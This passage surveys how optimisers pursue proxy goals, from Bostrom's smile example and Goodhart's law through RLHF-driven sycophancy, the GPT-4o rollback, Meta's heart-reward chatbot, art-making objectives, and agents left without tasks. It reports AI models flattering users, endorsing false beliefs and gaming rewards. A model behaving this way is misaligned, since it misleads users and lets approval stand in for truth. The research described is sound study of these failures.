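Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, defines it as an AI doing what people ask when the best way to do it is unforeseen and destructive. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes his main example, in which programmers try to repair the goal.

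| Goal | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| "Make us smile" | Paralyses people's facial muscles in a smile |
| "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles" | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| "Make us happy" | Puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leaves them on |

The paralysed smile is a failure under all three theories of a good life, but the electrodes come close to the best possible result if pleasure is all that matters. Programmers who are horrified by the electrodes have discovered that they value something besides pleasure. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, and many people say no. The electrodes therefore show that the programmers chose the wrong goal, not that the AI misread it.

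Bostrom's example assumes an AI that can operate on people's brains and that maximises a fixed function, whatever its programmers intended. A current chatbot asked to make a friend smile will probably suggest a joke, because its training text contains many people who meant something like that. The reward that shapes a chatbot during training is closer to Bostrom's fixed function.

### Wanting, rewarding and pursuing

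Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what a designer wants, from the explicit incentives, which are what the training or search process rewards. Agents that can learn may also develop agent incentives, which are goals of their own. The researchers' main example is biological evolution, which they treat as if it had been a project to create beneficial intelligence.

| Layer | Evolution | A machine for making people happy |
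|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Beneficial general intelligence | Happy people |
| Explicit incentives | Surviving and reproducing | Smiles, or users' approval |
| Agent incentives | Food, sex and other human desires | Unknown until someone studies the trained agent |

Mismatches can arise between any two of these layers. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, even though its designer wanted a clean floor. Human hunger shows a different mismatch, which arose because our surroundings changed while the desire stayed much the same. Hunger encouraged our ancestors to eat enough to survive and reproduce, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

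The smiley argument is about the difference between what Hibbard wanted and what his machine would reward. He assumed that hard-wiring would make the machine pursue the reward itself. But a machine that only learned from the reward could come to pursue something else that accompanied smiles in training, such as working cameras or birthday parties, and nobody could find out which by reading the reward function.

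Ecoffet and colleagues think it can be good for agents to depart from the incentive that produced them. Evolution rewarded people for reproducing, but people use birth control and spend time on love, justice and scholarship, which a society bent on maximising reproduction would cut back as inefficient. The researchers think nearly everything of moral worth exists because people stopped serving that incentive. They suggest that designers of open-ended search may likewise want agents that go beyond what the search rewarded.

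However, people judge this history by human values, which are themselves a product of the departure they are judging. Someone who cared only about reproduction would call birth control a disaster. A designer needs to know whether an agent that drifts away from its reward will drift towards what the designer wanted, and one favourable case doesn't settle that. Greater intelligence may not help either. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could understand that its goal is trivial and still pursue it.

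### The arithmetic of proxies

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. For an optimiser with a proxy goal, the size of the effect depends on the kind of errors in the proxy.

Let *V* be the true value of an option to the designer and *E* the error in measuring it, so that the proxy score is

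*P* = *V* + *E*.

Suppose *V* and *E* are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 100 random options. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen option scores about 3.5 on average. True value and error contribute equally to the scores, so half of this, about 1.8, is true value.

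| Options considered | Average proxy score of the winner | Its average true value | True value if the designer could choose by *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Under these assumptions, the score overstates the true value of the chosen option, and the gap grows as the search widens, but a wider search still helps. It helps less when the proxy is noisier. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 100 options has a true value of only about 0.8.

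The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, which means that most are small but a few are enormous. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x* for every *x* above 1, so one option in a hundred has an error above 100. The highest-scoring of 100 options then typically scores about 145, but its true value averages about 0.02. With 10,000 options, the typical top score passes 14,000 and the average true value falls to about 0.0002. The largest error is so much bigger than any difference in true value that it determines which option scores highest. If true value had an equally heavy tail, a huge score could come from either a high true value or a large error, and a wide search might still find better options.

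The assumption that approval is most likely to violate is that errors are independent of true value. An answer that tells a user they are right may earn approval because it leaves out the correction they needed. If true values and errors again follow bell curves, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with true value, the top-scoring option of 100 scores 3.4 on average. That is almost the same as in the first example, but the option's true value averages −1.1. A random choice would be better on average, and the designer couldn't tell this from the score.

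Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this problem for language models. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward, *r*, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training optimises. The change in how often any behaviour *g* occurs is then

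Cov(*g*, *e*^(β*r*)) / E[*e*^(β*r*)],

with both terms calculated for the original model's answers. The covariance is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger multipliers.

For instance, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Training raises this rate to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. A model that started at 0.1% would reach only 2% at β = 3. Shapira and colleagues also show that a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy under strong optimisation, even when corrections earn more on average.

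They tested the idea on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Considering more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher, and rarer on the others. They had measured the rewards on a different model's answers, so they could predict the direction of the change before optimising.

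### When approval was the proxy

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the updated model was flattering people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

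The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't publish a measurement of how much sycophancy increased or an experiment separating the ratings from the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

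According to the post-mortem, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease and released the update. But the trial had measured approval, partly through the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded, so it was badly suited to finding answers that people liked but shouldn't have.

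*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. Users of the company's chatbot could put a heart on a message, and did so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which messages would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. This correlation doesn't show that hearts track happiness.

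They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
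| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is more certain but still small in absolute terms. In a million messages, the version with the highest weight would receive about 280 more hearts and write "bye" in about 21,000 more messages. When one user typed gibberish several times, this version said goodbye each time.

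The goodbyes came from the training data. Users often gave a heart as they left, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Goodbyes usually followed a pleasant conversation, but the trained model said goodbye without having one first. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots in public use, found a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also rated final answers but not clarifying questions, so a model that predicted ratings favoured long answers over asking what the user meant. The model's predictions generally agreed with the researchers' main measure of quality, but the researchers judged the ratings unsuitable for direct optimisation and kept them as one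 extra score for ranking candidate answers.

### Creative, or only unintended?

None of this behaviour was creative by the usual standard in creativity research, which requires both novelty and value. Flattery isn't new, and it has little value to a person who needed the truth. The repeated goodbyes were closer to new, since nobody asked for them, but the model learned the habit from messages that had already earned hearts, and a goodbye in the middle of a conversation is useless.

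Much of it was also foreseeable. Before the GPT-4o update, Sharma and colleagues had found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Anyone who knew this could have expected that rewarding approval would encourage agreement. The results of Han and colleagues were also predictable, because their reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

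In hindsight, it is easy to exaggerate how predictable this was. The data contained the link between goodbyes and hearts, but it also contained thousands of other patterns, and someone would have had to pick out this one before training. OpenAI's staff knew about the risk but did not foresee that this particular combination of changes would have such a large effect. A forecaster could have predicted more flattery, but not how much more or which phrases would express it.

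These were also weak optimisers compared with the machines Hibbard and Bostrom imagined. They could act only by writing messages, and Han and colleagues chose among just four candidate answers at a time and penalised drift from the original model. A stronger search might find ways of winning approval that don't appear in past conversations, just as digital evolution found exploits its programmers had never seen. In Meta's experiment, optimisation made the chatbot more uniform. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, ended more conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that reward.

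## Art as an objective

"Make art" gives an optimiser even less to measure than "make people happy". A smile is some evidence of happiness, but there is no comparable sign of a good picture, and critics who admire the same painting often disagree about why. Anyone who builds an art-making program has to choose something else for it to maximise, or let people pick the pictures without a score. Programs meant to make art behave very differently depending on this choice.

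### Rewarding what an observer learns

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, starts from compression, which means describing data in fewer bits by using the patterns in it. A list of a thousand coin tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails shrinks to a short instruction, "repeat heads, tails 500 times". A list of fair tosses almost never shrinks at all. In this theory, data is more beautiful to an observer the more briefly that observer can describe it, but it is interesting only while the description is getting shorter. The reward is therefore

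reward = length of the description before learning − length after learning.

| What the observer studies | Before | After | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern with a regularity the observer hadn't noticed | 1,000 bits | 900 bits | 100 |
| Pure noise | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| A pattern the observer already knows | 50 bits | 50 bits | 0 |

The familiar pattern is the most beautiful of the three because it has the shortest description, but it brings no reward. Noise also brings no reward because it contains no regularity to find, even though each toss is surprising in the usual statistical sense.

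Schmidhuber's design for such an agent has two parts. A compressor keeps improving its description of everything the agent has observed. A second program chooses the agent's actions and receives a reward when they make the growing record of observations easier to compress. He regards the creativity of artists and musicians as a by-product of this process.

The reward is an exact formula, but an agent can't keep getting reward from a single work for long. A description that starts at 1,000 bits can't shrink by more than 1,000 bits, so the agent has to find or make something else to get more reward. A forecaster can predict that the agent will avoid both random noise and repetition. To predict what it will make next, the forecaster would need to know which regularities the agent hasn't yet learned but could.

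The formula doesn't take an audience into account. An agent could make as much progress on bus timetables as on music, and its latest pattern would bore people who already knew it. An agent that could edit its own compressor might also erase what it had learned and collect the same 100 bits again, unless the designer penalized forgetting. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the theory to infants, mathematicians, dancers and comedians. People also make art for money or for a friend's birthday, so the theory can explain at most part of what artists do.

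### Departing from known styles

A more direct approach is to reward a program for breaking with existing art. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, did this by altering a generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks against each other. One, the generator, produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from the real images in a collection. A generator that fully succeeds makes pictures that could have come from the collection, which Elgammal and his co-authors considered a limit on its creativity.

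A creative adversarial network has two conflicting aims. Its pictures should stay close to art in general but move as far as possible from established styles. Static falls short because it doesn't look like art, and a skilful imitation of Monet falls short because it belongs to a known style. The program does best with a picture that resembles art but fits no style it has learned.

In the experiments, people couldn't tell the program's pictures from work by contemporary artists shown at leading art fairs. This is evidence that the pictures passed as art, but a good imitation could pass too.

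The objective also doesn't push the program to keep changing its style. The program learns what counts as an established style from pictures that artists had already made. Unless somebody adds the program's own pictures to that collection, a style it invents will still count as a departure from established styles, however often the program repeats it. Novelty search avoids this problem by keeping an archive of its own discoveries.

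### People choosing without a target

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, relied on its users rather than a formula to judge art. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe the site as an online community whose members evolved pictures, shared them and continued evolving one another's work. Users picked the most appealing pictures from a small set, and the program bred a new set from their choices, with random changes.

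A small neural network draws each picture. It takes a point's position and distance from the centre, and returns the point's brightness. Inside the network, simple mathematical functions feed into one another. If an early function is symmetrical, everything built on it can be symmetrical too, so one mutation may change both halves of a face. The first networks have five connections, and mutations add more over generations.

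The site's best-known picture is a skull, which took 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the users who picked them weren't trying to make a skull. Newcomers with no particular picture in mind often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, while people who set out to make a flower or a butterfly usually failed.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested how setting a target affects evolution. They took six pictures that Picbreeder users had already evolved and ran the same software with each one as the goal. A score based on a point-by-point comparison with the target replaced the human chooser. Each candidate scored 1 − *err*², where *err* was its average difference from the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.75 counted as success. They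 ran the search 20 times for each target, with up to 30,000 generations of 150 pictures per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original | Connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
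| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

This may be because the eye's ancestors on Picbreeder looked nothing like an eye for about seven generations, so a program that rewards resemblance would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would work even less well, since it would give these ancestors lower scores. The successful runs built up their pictures piece by piece, which left them with larger networks. When the researchers supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and let evolution adjust only the strengths of its five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, so the score was a workable guide once the structure was in place.

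The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. The 74 generations include only the steps that led to the skull, not the other pictures that users bred along the way. Picbreeder's users also had to find only *some* appealing picture, whereas each automated run had to find a particular one. Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. They value Picbreeder because it keeps producing interesting pictures, and they doubt that hitting the same target repeatedly is a fair test of such a system.

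The search method matters as well as the target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that evolution fails when it aims only at one of Picbreeder's pictures, but that adding a method that preserves variety along the way helps. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a fixed network's weights in the direction that reduces its error, works well when aimed at the same pictures. A target is therefore a serious handicap for this kind of evolution, but not for every optimiser.

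### Imitation and approval

Current language and image models learn mainly by imitation. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing, and an image model learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. Many models are then trained further to give answers that people approve of. This training determines what a model writes when a user asks for a poem, and it does not necessarily reward the model for writing a different poem each time.

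The objectives differ most clearly when a program makes its best work a second time.

| What the program is rewarded for | Result of an exact repeat |
|---|---|
| The observer's learning | No reward, because the observer has nothing left to learn from it |
| Departure from known styles | The same reward, unless the first copy has joined the known styles |
| Users' choices, as on Picbreeder | Depends on whether anyone still finds it appealing |
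| Imitation and approval | The same reward, if each answer receives its own score |

Training on approval can also narrow a model's range, by the same arithmetic that increases flattery. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40% of its metaphors and uses many other images in the rest. If the river gets a reward of 1 and every other image gets 0, the river's share rises to 64% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2, where β is again the strength of the training. If every image gets the same reward, the shares don't change. Approval therefore reduces variety when it favours what is already common, and could increase variety if it favoured what is rare.

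### Similar answers to open requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this kind of sameness in answers to real requests. They extracted 26,070 requests with many acceptable answers from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for closer study. Each of 25 language models answered all 100 requests 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. Another model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

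When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model gave exactly the same motto for a social-media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different model families, also shared several phrases in their descriptions of a phone case.

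Jiang and her co-authors didn't identify the cause, but they list shared training data and training on human approval among the possibilities. They also found a weakness in the reward models that stand in for this approval. They collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers, and the reward models' scores matched these ratings less well among answers of similar quality. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, a language model trained with it will learn to favour that answer. Some of the drop is a statistical effect, however, because correlations tend to weaken when the answers differ less in quality.

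Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object mainly to the standard of comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone even when their ideas differ. A similarity score of 0.8 looks extreme when compared with random pairs of answers to *different* requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. Using answers from 43 of the original models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

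| Pairs of answers to the same request | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported for a sampling method meant to add variety | 61% |
| Pairs with different ideas, sorted by a clustering program | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas, sorted by a language model | 20% |

By this comparison, much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same question, though a two- to threefold difference remains. Jiang and colleagues now describe their comparison as only a reference for the scale.

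The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two groups on the paper's plot, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found only one large group. Of 2,150 answers from the original study's models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% used a river. The answers are therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the description of two groups implied. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other subjects would probably show less concentration.

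Neither study compared the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, and human volunteers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. These experiments therefore don't show whether the models are less original than people.

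A forecaster can predict most of those 750 answers without the human comparison. Guessing a river every time will be right about four times in five, even though the request allows thousands of other images and the exact wording varies. The first premise, that many different outcomes can satisfy a broad goal, is true of this request but gives almost no help in predicting the answers.

### Asking for variety

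Variety depends partly on how a model selects its words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which excludes unlikely words using a threshold that changes with the model's confidence. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but the similarities in the table remained high. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is little evidence about other remedies, because they read the min-p developers' own human evaluations as showing that the method had never increased diversity.

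They tested rewording the request instead, with 12 subjects, 15 models and 50 answers for each combination. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. All five rewordings increased the measured spread of the answers' meanings, and the poet version more than tripled one measure of that spread. Among the answers that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings.

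The number of distinct ideas barely changed. Measured as the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, it rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance. The share of answers too unclear to sort rose from 20% to around 40%. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were good. A user can steer a model away from its most common cliché with one sentence, but these results don't show that the model then produces many more ideas.

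### Pictures passed back and forth

An agent working alone often feeds its own output into its next step, which can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied this in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* by running two models in a loop for 100 rounds. The image model Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a sentence. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the image model drew a new picture from that description.

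The researchers used 100 starting sentences, chosen to be as different as possible, and seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions, for 700 runs in total. One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a peace deal. It moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended in a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. More randomness made each step larger but led to much the same groups.

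A small bias is enough to cause this kind of drift. Suppose a picture of a lighthouse stays one in 98% of rounds, and any other picture turns into one in 5% of rounds. If no run starts with a lighthouse, about 55% of runs show one after 20 rounds and about 71% after 100. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze blames the training data, saying the models' common ground is whatever people tend to photograph.

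All 16 pairings of four image models with four describing models gave similar results, and the choice of describing model affected the size of the steps far more than the choice of image model did. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* reports 2026 experiments with a related loop, in which successive images soon became similar. This shows that the loop settles down, but loops with different starting points could still settle in different places.

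The figure of 12 motifs is approximate because the grouping method requires a judgement about how many groups to use. When Hintze and colleagues analysed each randomness setting separately, they needed about 14 to 20 groups. Some groups are also very broad, such as one for landscapes and animals in dramatic light. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, a picture sometimes switched to a different stock motif after several hundred rounds.

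The models' task was to describe a picture and redraw it, not to invent anything, and a 50-word limit forced them to leave out details that they then had to fill in. Something similar happened when the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had volunteers pass stories along a chain from memory. The stories drifted towards what the volunteers already found familiar. The picture experiment is good evidence that a loop of models won't produce variety by itself, but weaker evidence about an agent instructed to seek it.

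### Models as Picbreeder users

Earle and colleagues came closer to testing such an agent. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. In each session, the model started from a published picture or a random set. It chose parents for 20 generations according to its own preferences, with no target, then published a picture with a title. The researchers ran each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run, and compared the results with the archive made by human users.

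To measure variety, they calculated how far the pictures, and separately the meanings of their captions, spread out from 100 representative examples.

| Who chose the pictures | Spread of the pictures | Spread of the captions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices throughout) | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of its selection steps random | 0.638 | 0.717 |
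| The model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |

Left to itself, the model published dozens of near-copies of the same few forms, such as foxes and fishbones, and its archive was hardly more varied than one built at random. A longer memory didn't reliably help. When the model could see its last ten steps, several runs filled up with soda cans viewed from above. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept trying to perfect particular images.

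The human users had moved in larger jumps than the model. One line of their pictures went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The model also reached a car, but through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

Giving the model different personalities raised the scores, and with 1,000 personalities the captions varied slightly more than those for the human archive. But in the runs with many personalities, 10 to 20% of what the model published was noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. These may have scored well because the captioning model described each one differently. Measured variety is a proxy goal, and a program can increase it without making anything a person would want to look at.

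The people and the model used the same kind of networks and similar controls, and both were free to make any picture the system could draw, with no set target. That freedom therefore can't explain why the human archive was richer. Thousands of people contributed their different tastes to it, whereas the model had only one taste until the researchers added others by hand. With only ten personalities, the pictures were slightly less varied than those the model made without any. One agent, whose personality made it search for the dry red of terracotta clay, kept publishing almost identical red rectangles.

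## Language-model agents left to choose

The model used in place of Picbreeder's users could make any picture the system could draw, but could do nothing else. Other researchers have given language-model agents a memory, a set of tools or a computer, told them to do as they liked, and recorded what they did.

### Ten cycles with no task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial models as agents, three times each. He told every agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle, the agent reasoned, used its tools and then wrote a private note, which was its starting point for the next cycle. It could also store notes in a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who answered but didn't normally start a conversation. It couldn't run code.

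Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents built a project, some ran experiments on themselves, and some reflected on their own nature.

| Model | Project | Self-experiment | Reflection | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
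| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

One o3 agent began with the scent trails that ants lay to mark good routes. It proposed adding "negative pheromones" to mark bad ones, wrote an algorithm, analysed a small version mathematically and wrote a program to test it. Because it couldn't run the program, it worked through the code in words and reported four bugs. Szeider calls the algorithm novel but doesn't compare it with earlier work on ant-inspired methods, so it may have been new only to the agent.

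An Opus agent started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It moved on to theories of consciousness and finally concluded that its exchange with the operator must end because the operator was mortal. Szeider does not claim that the agents were conscious, and thinks the most likely explanation for their behavior is their training on human text.

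A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own actions. It forecast that its first act in cycle 9 would be a message to the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead it read the self-description stored in its memory. It then changed the experiment to predict only the category of its next act, memory or message, and the run ended there. The Gemini runs averaged 32 memory operations and about five messages, so an observer who knew these counts would have had good reason to predict a memory operation from the start.

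### How stable is a model's choice?

Szeider concludes that some models settle on one pattern deterministically. The pattern probably does depend on the model. If the 18 labels were unrelated to the model, three or more models would have matching labels in all three of their runs only about 1% of the time. But three runs are too few to show that a model always behaves the same way, because a model that reflects on itself in 60% of runs would do so in all three about 20% of the time.

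The runs were also less independent than they look. A model's temperature controls how random its word choices are, and Szeider set it between 0 and 0.2, so three runs with the same prompt are close to repeats of a single run. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok ran at 0 and produced all three patterns.

The operator may have influenced the themes. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent took up emergence as its topic. Of the 11 runs in which agents studied themselves, nine came from the three models that wrote to the operator most often. Those agents may have picked up the theme from the operator's replies, or agents already studying themselves may have had more to ask. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

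The prompt wasn't neutral either. Its description of the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" supplied an activity, and the line "You exist in cycles" supplied an obvious subject.

### A similar instruction in other surroundings

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) used a similar instruction at a temperature of 0.7, with many more runs. Most of their ten models were older or smaller, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. They placed agents in a nearly empty folder for 1,000 runs and in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, for another 2,400. In three-quarters of the runs, the prompt gave no task, such as "Do what you want." Each agent could take up to 50 turns in the folders of records.

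Agents without a task opened the records in 96.9% of runs, but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. They mostly read files and then reread them. In a typical run, Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 turns listing folders, and in between made four empty folders and wrote the same placeholder file three times. Some of this inactivity came from the set-up, which gave agents no way to ask anyone questions. In about a third of these runs, the agent noted that it needed an instruction.

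The experiment supports Szeider's view that the model matters. The share of runs that produced something ranged from none for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, and the models ranked in much the same order in the empty folder as among the records. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one set of runs, nine of the ten models had the same most common outcome as before, although a newer Claude model had replaced the original one. Rewording the prompt changed the rates considerably. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording, but nearly everything it wrote was still filler.

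Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In Szeider's, all three of its runs were about itself. In the other, it had public-service records available and chose those as its subject instead, typically reading each file once, writing a summary and stopping.

Agents with coding tools often choose beginners' exercises. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent free to set its own tasks wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and a temperature converter. It sometimes set itself the same task again because it had not recorded that the task was finished.

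Longer runs give an agent more time to develop its own concerns. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that shared a chat server with people. Most of their messages were reactions to a person or another agent. Under the default instructions of OpenClaw, the software they were built on, an agent has no independent goals, which may partly explain this. But the agents' unprompted writing became easier to tell apart over time, so an agent's history, as well as its model, may come to affect what it writes.

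### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents far more to choose from. Sage, the non-profit behind the website AI Digest, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat. Staff assign a new open-ended goal every one to four weeks, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* In some weeks, they ask the agents to choose a goal themselves.

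AI Digest publishes the staff's opening message for each week, followed by an account written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The warning is justified, since AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, the account of a free week in August 2025, reports that an agent playing the number puzzle 2048 made its first 512 tile and later celebrated its first 128 tile. This is impossible because a player has to make 128 tiles before making a 512. The choices below come from the same kind of account, in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), *Each agent* (2025) and *Pick your own goal* (2026), so their broad outlines deserve more trust than their details.

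| Agent | October 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer-generated art | Philosophical letters to people | A website for a "time capsule" of the village |
| GPT-5 | An archive of AI research papers | Emptying its inbox | A tool that checks calendar files |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A news digest | A catalogue of supposed computer bugs | Repairing its email login |
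| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not yet in the village | A dashboard of the village's activity | A dashboard of agents' contributions |

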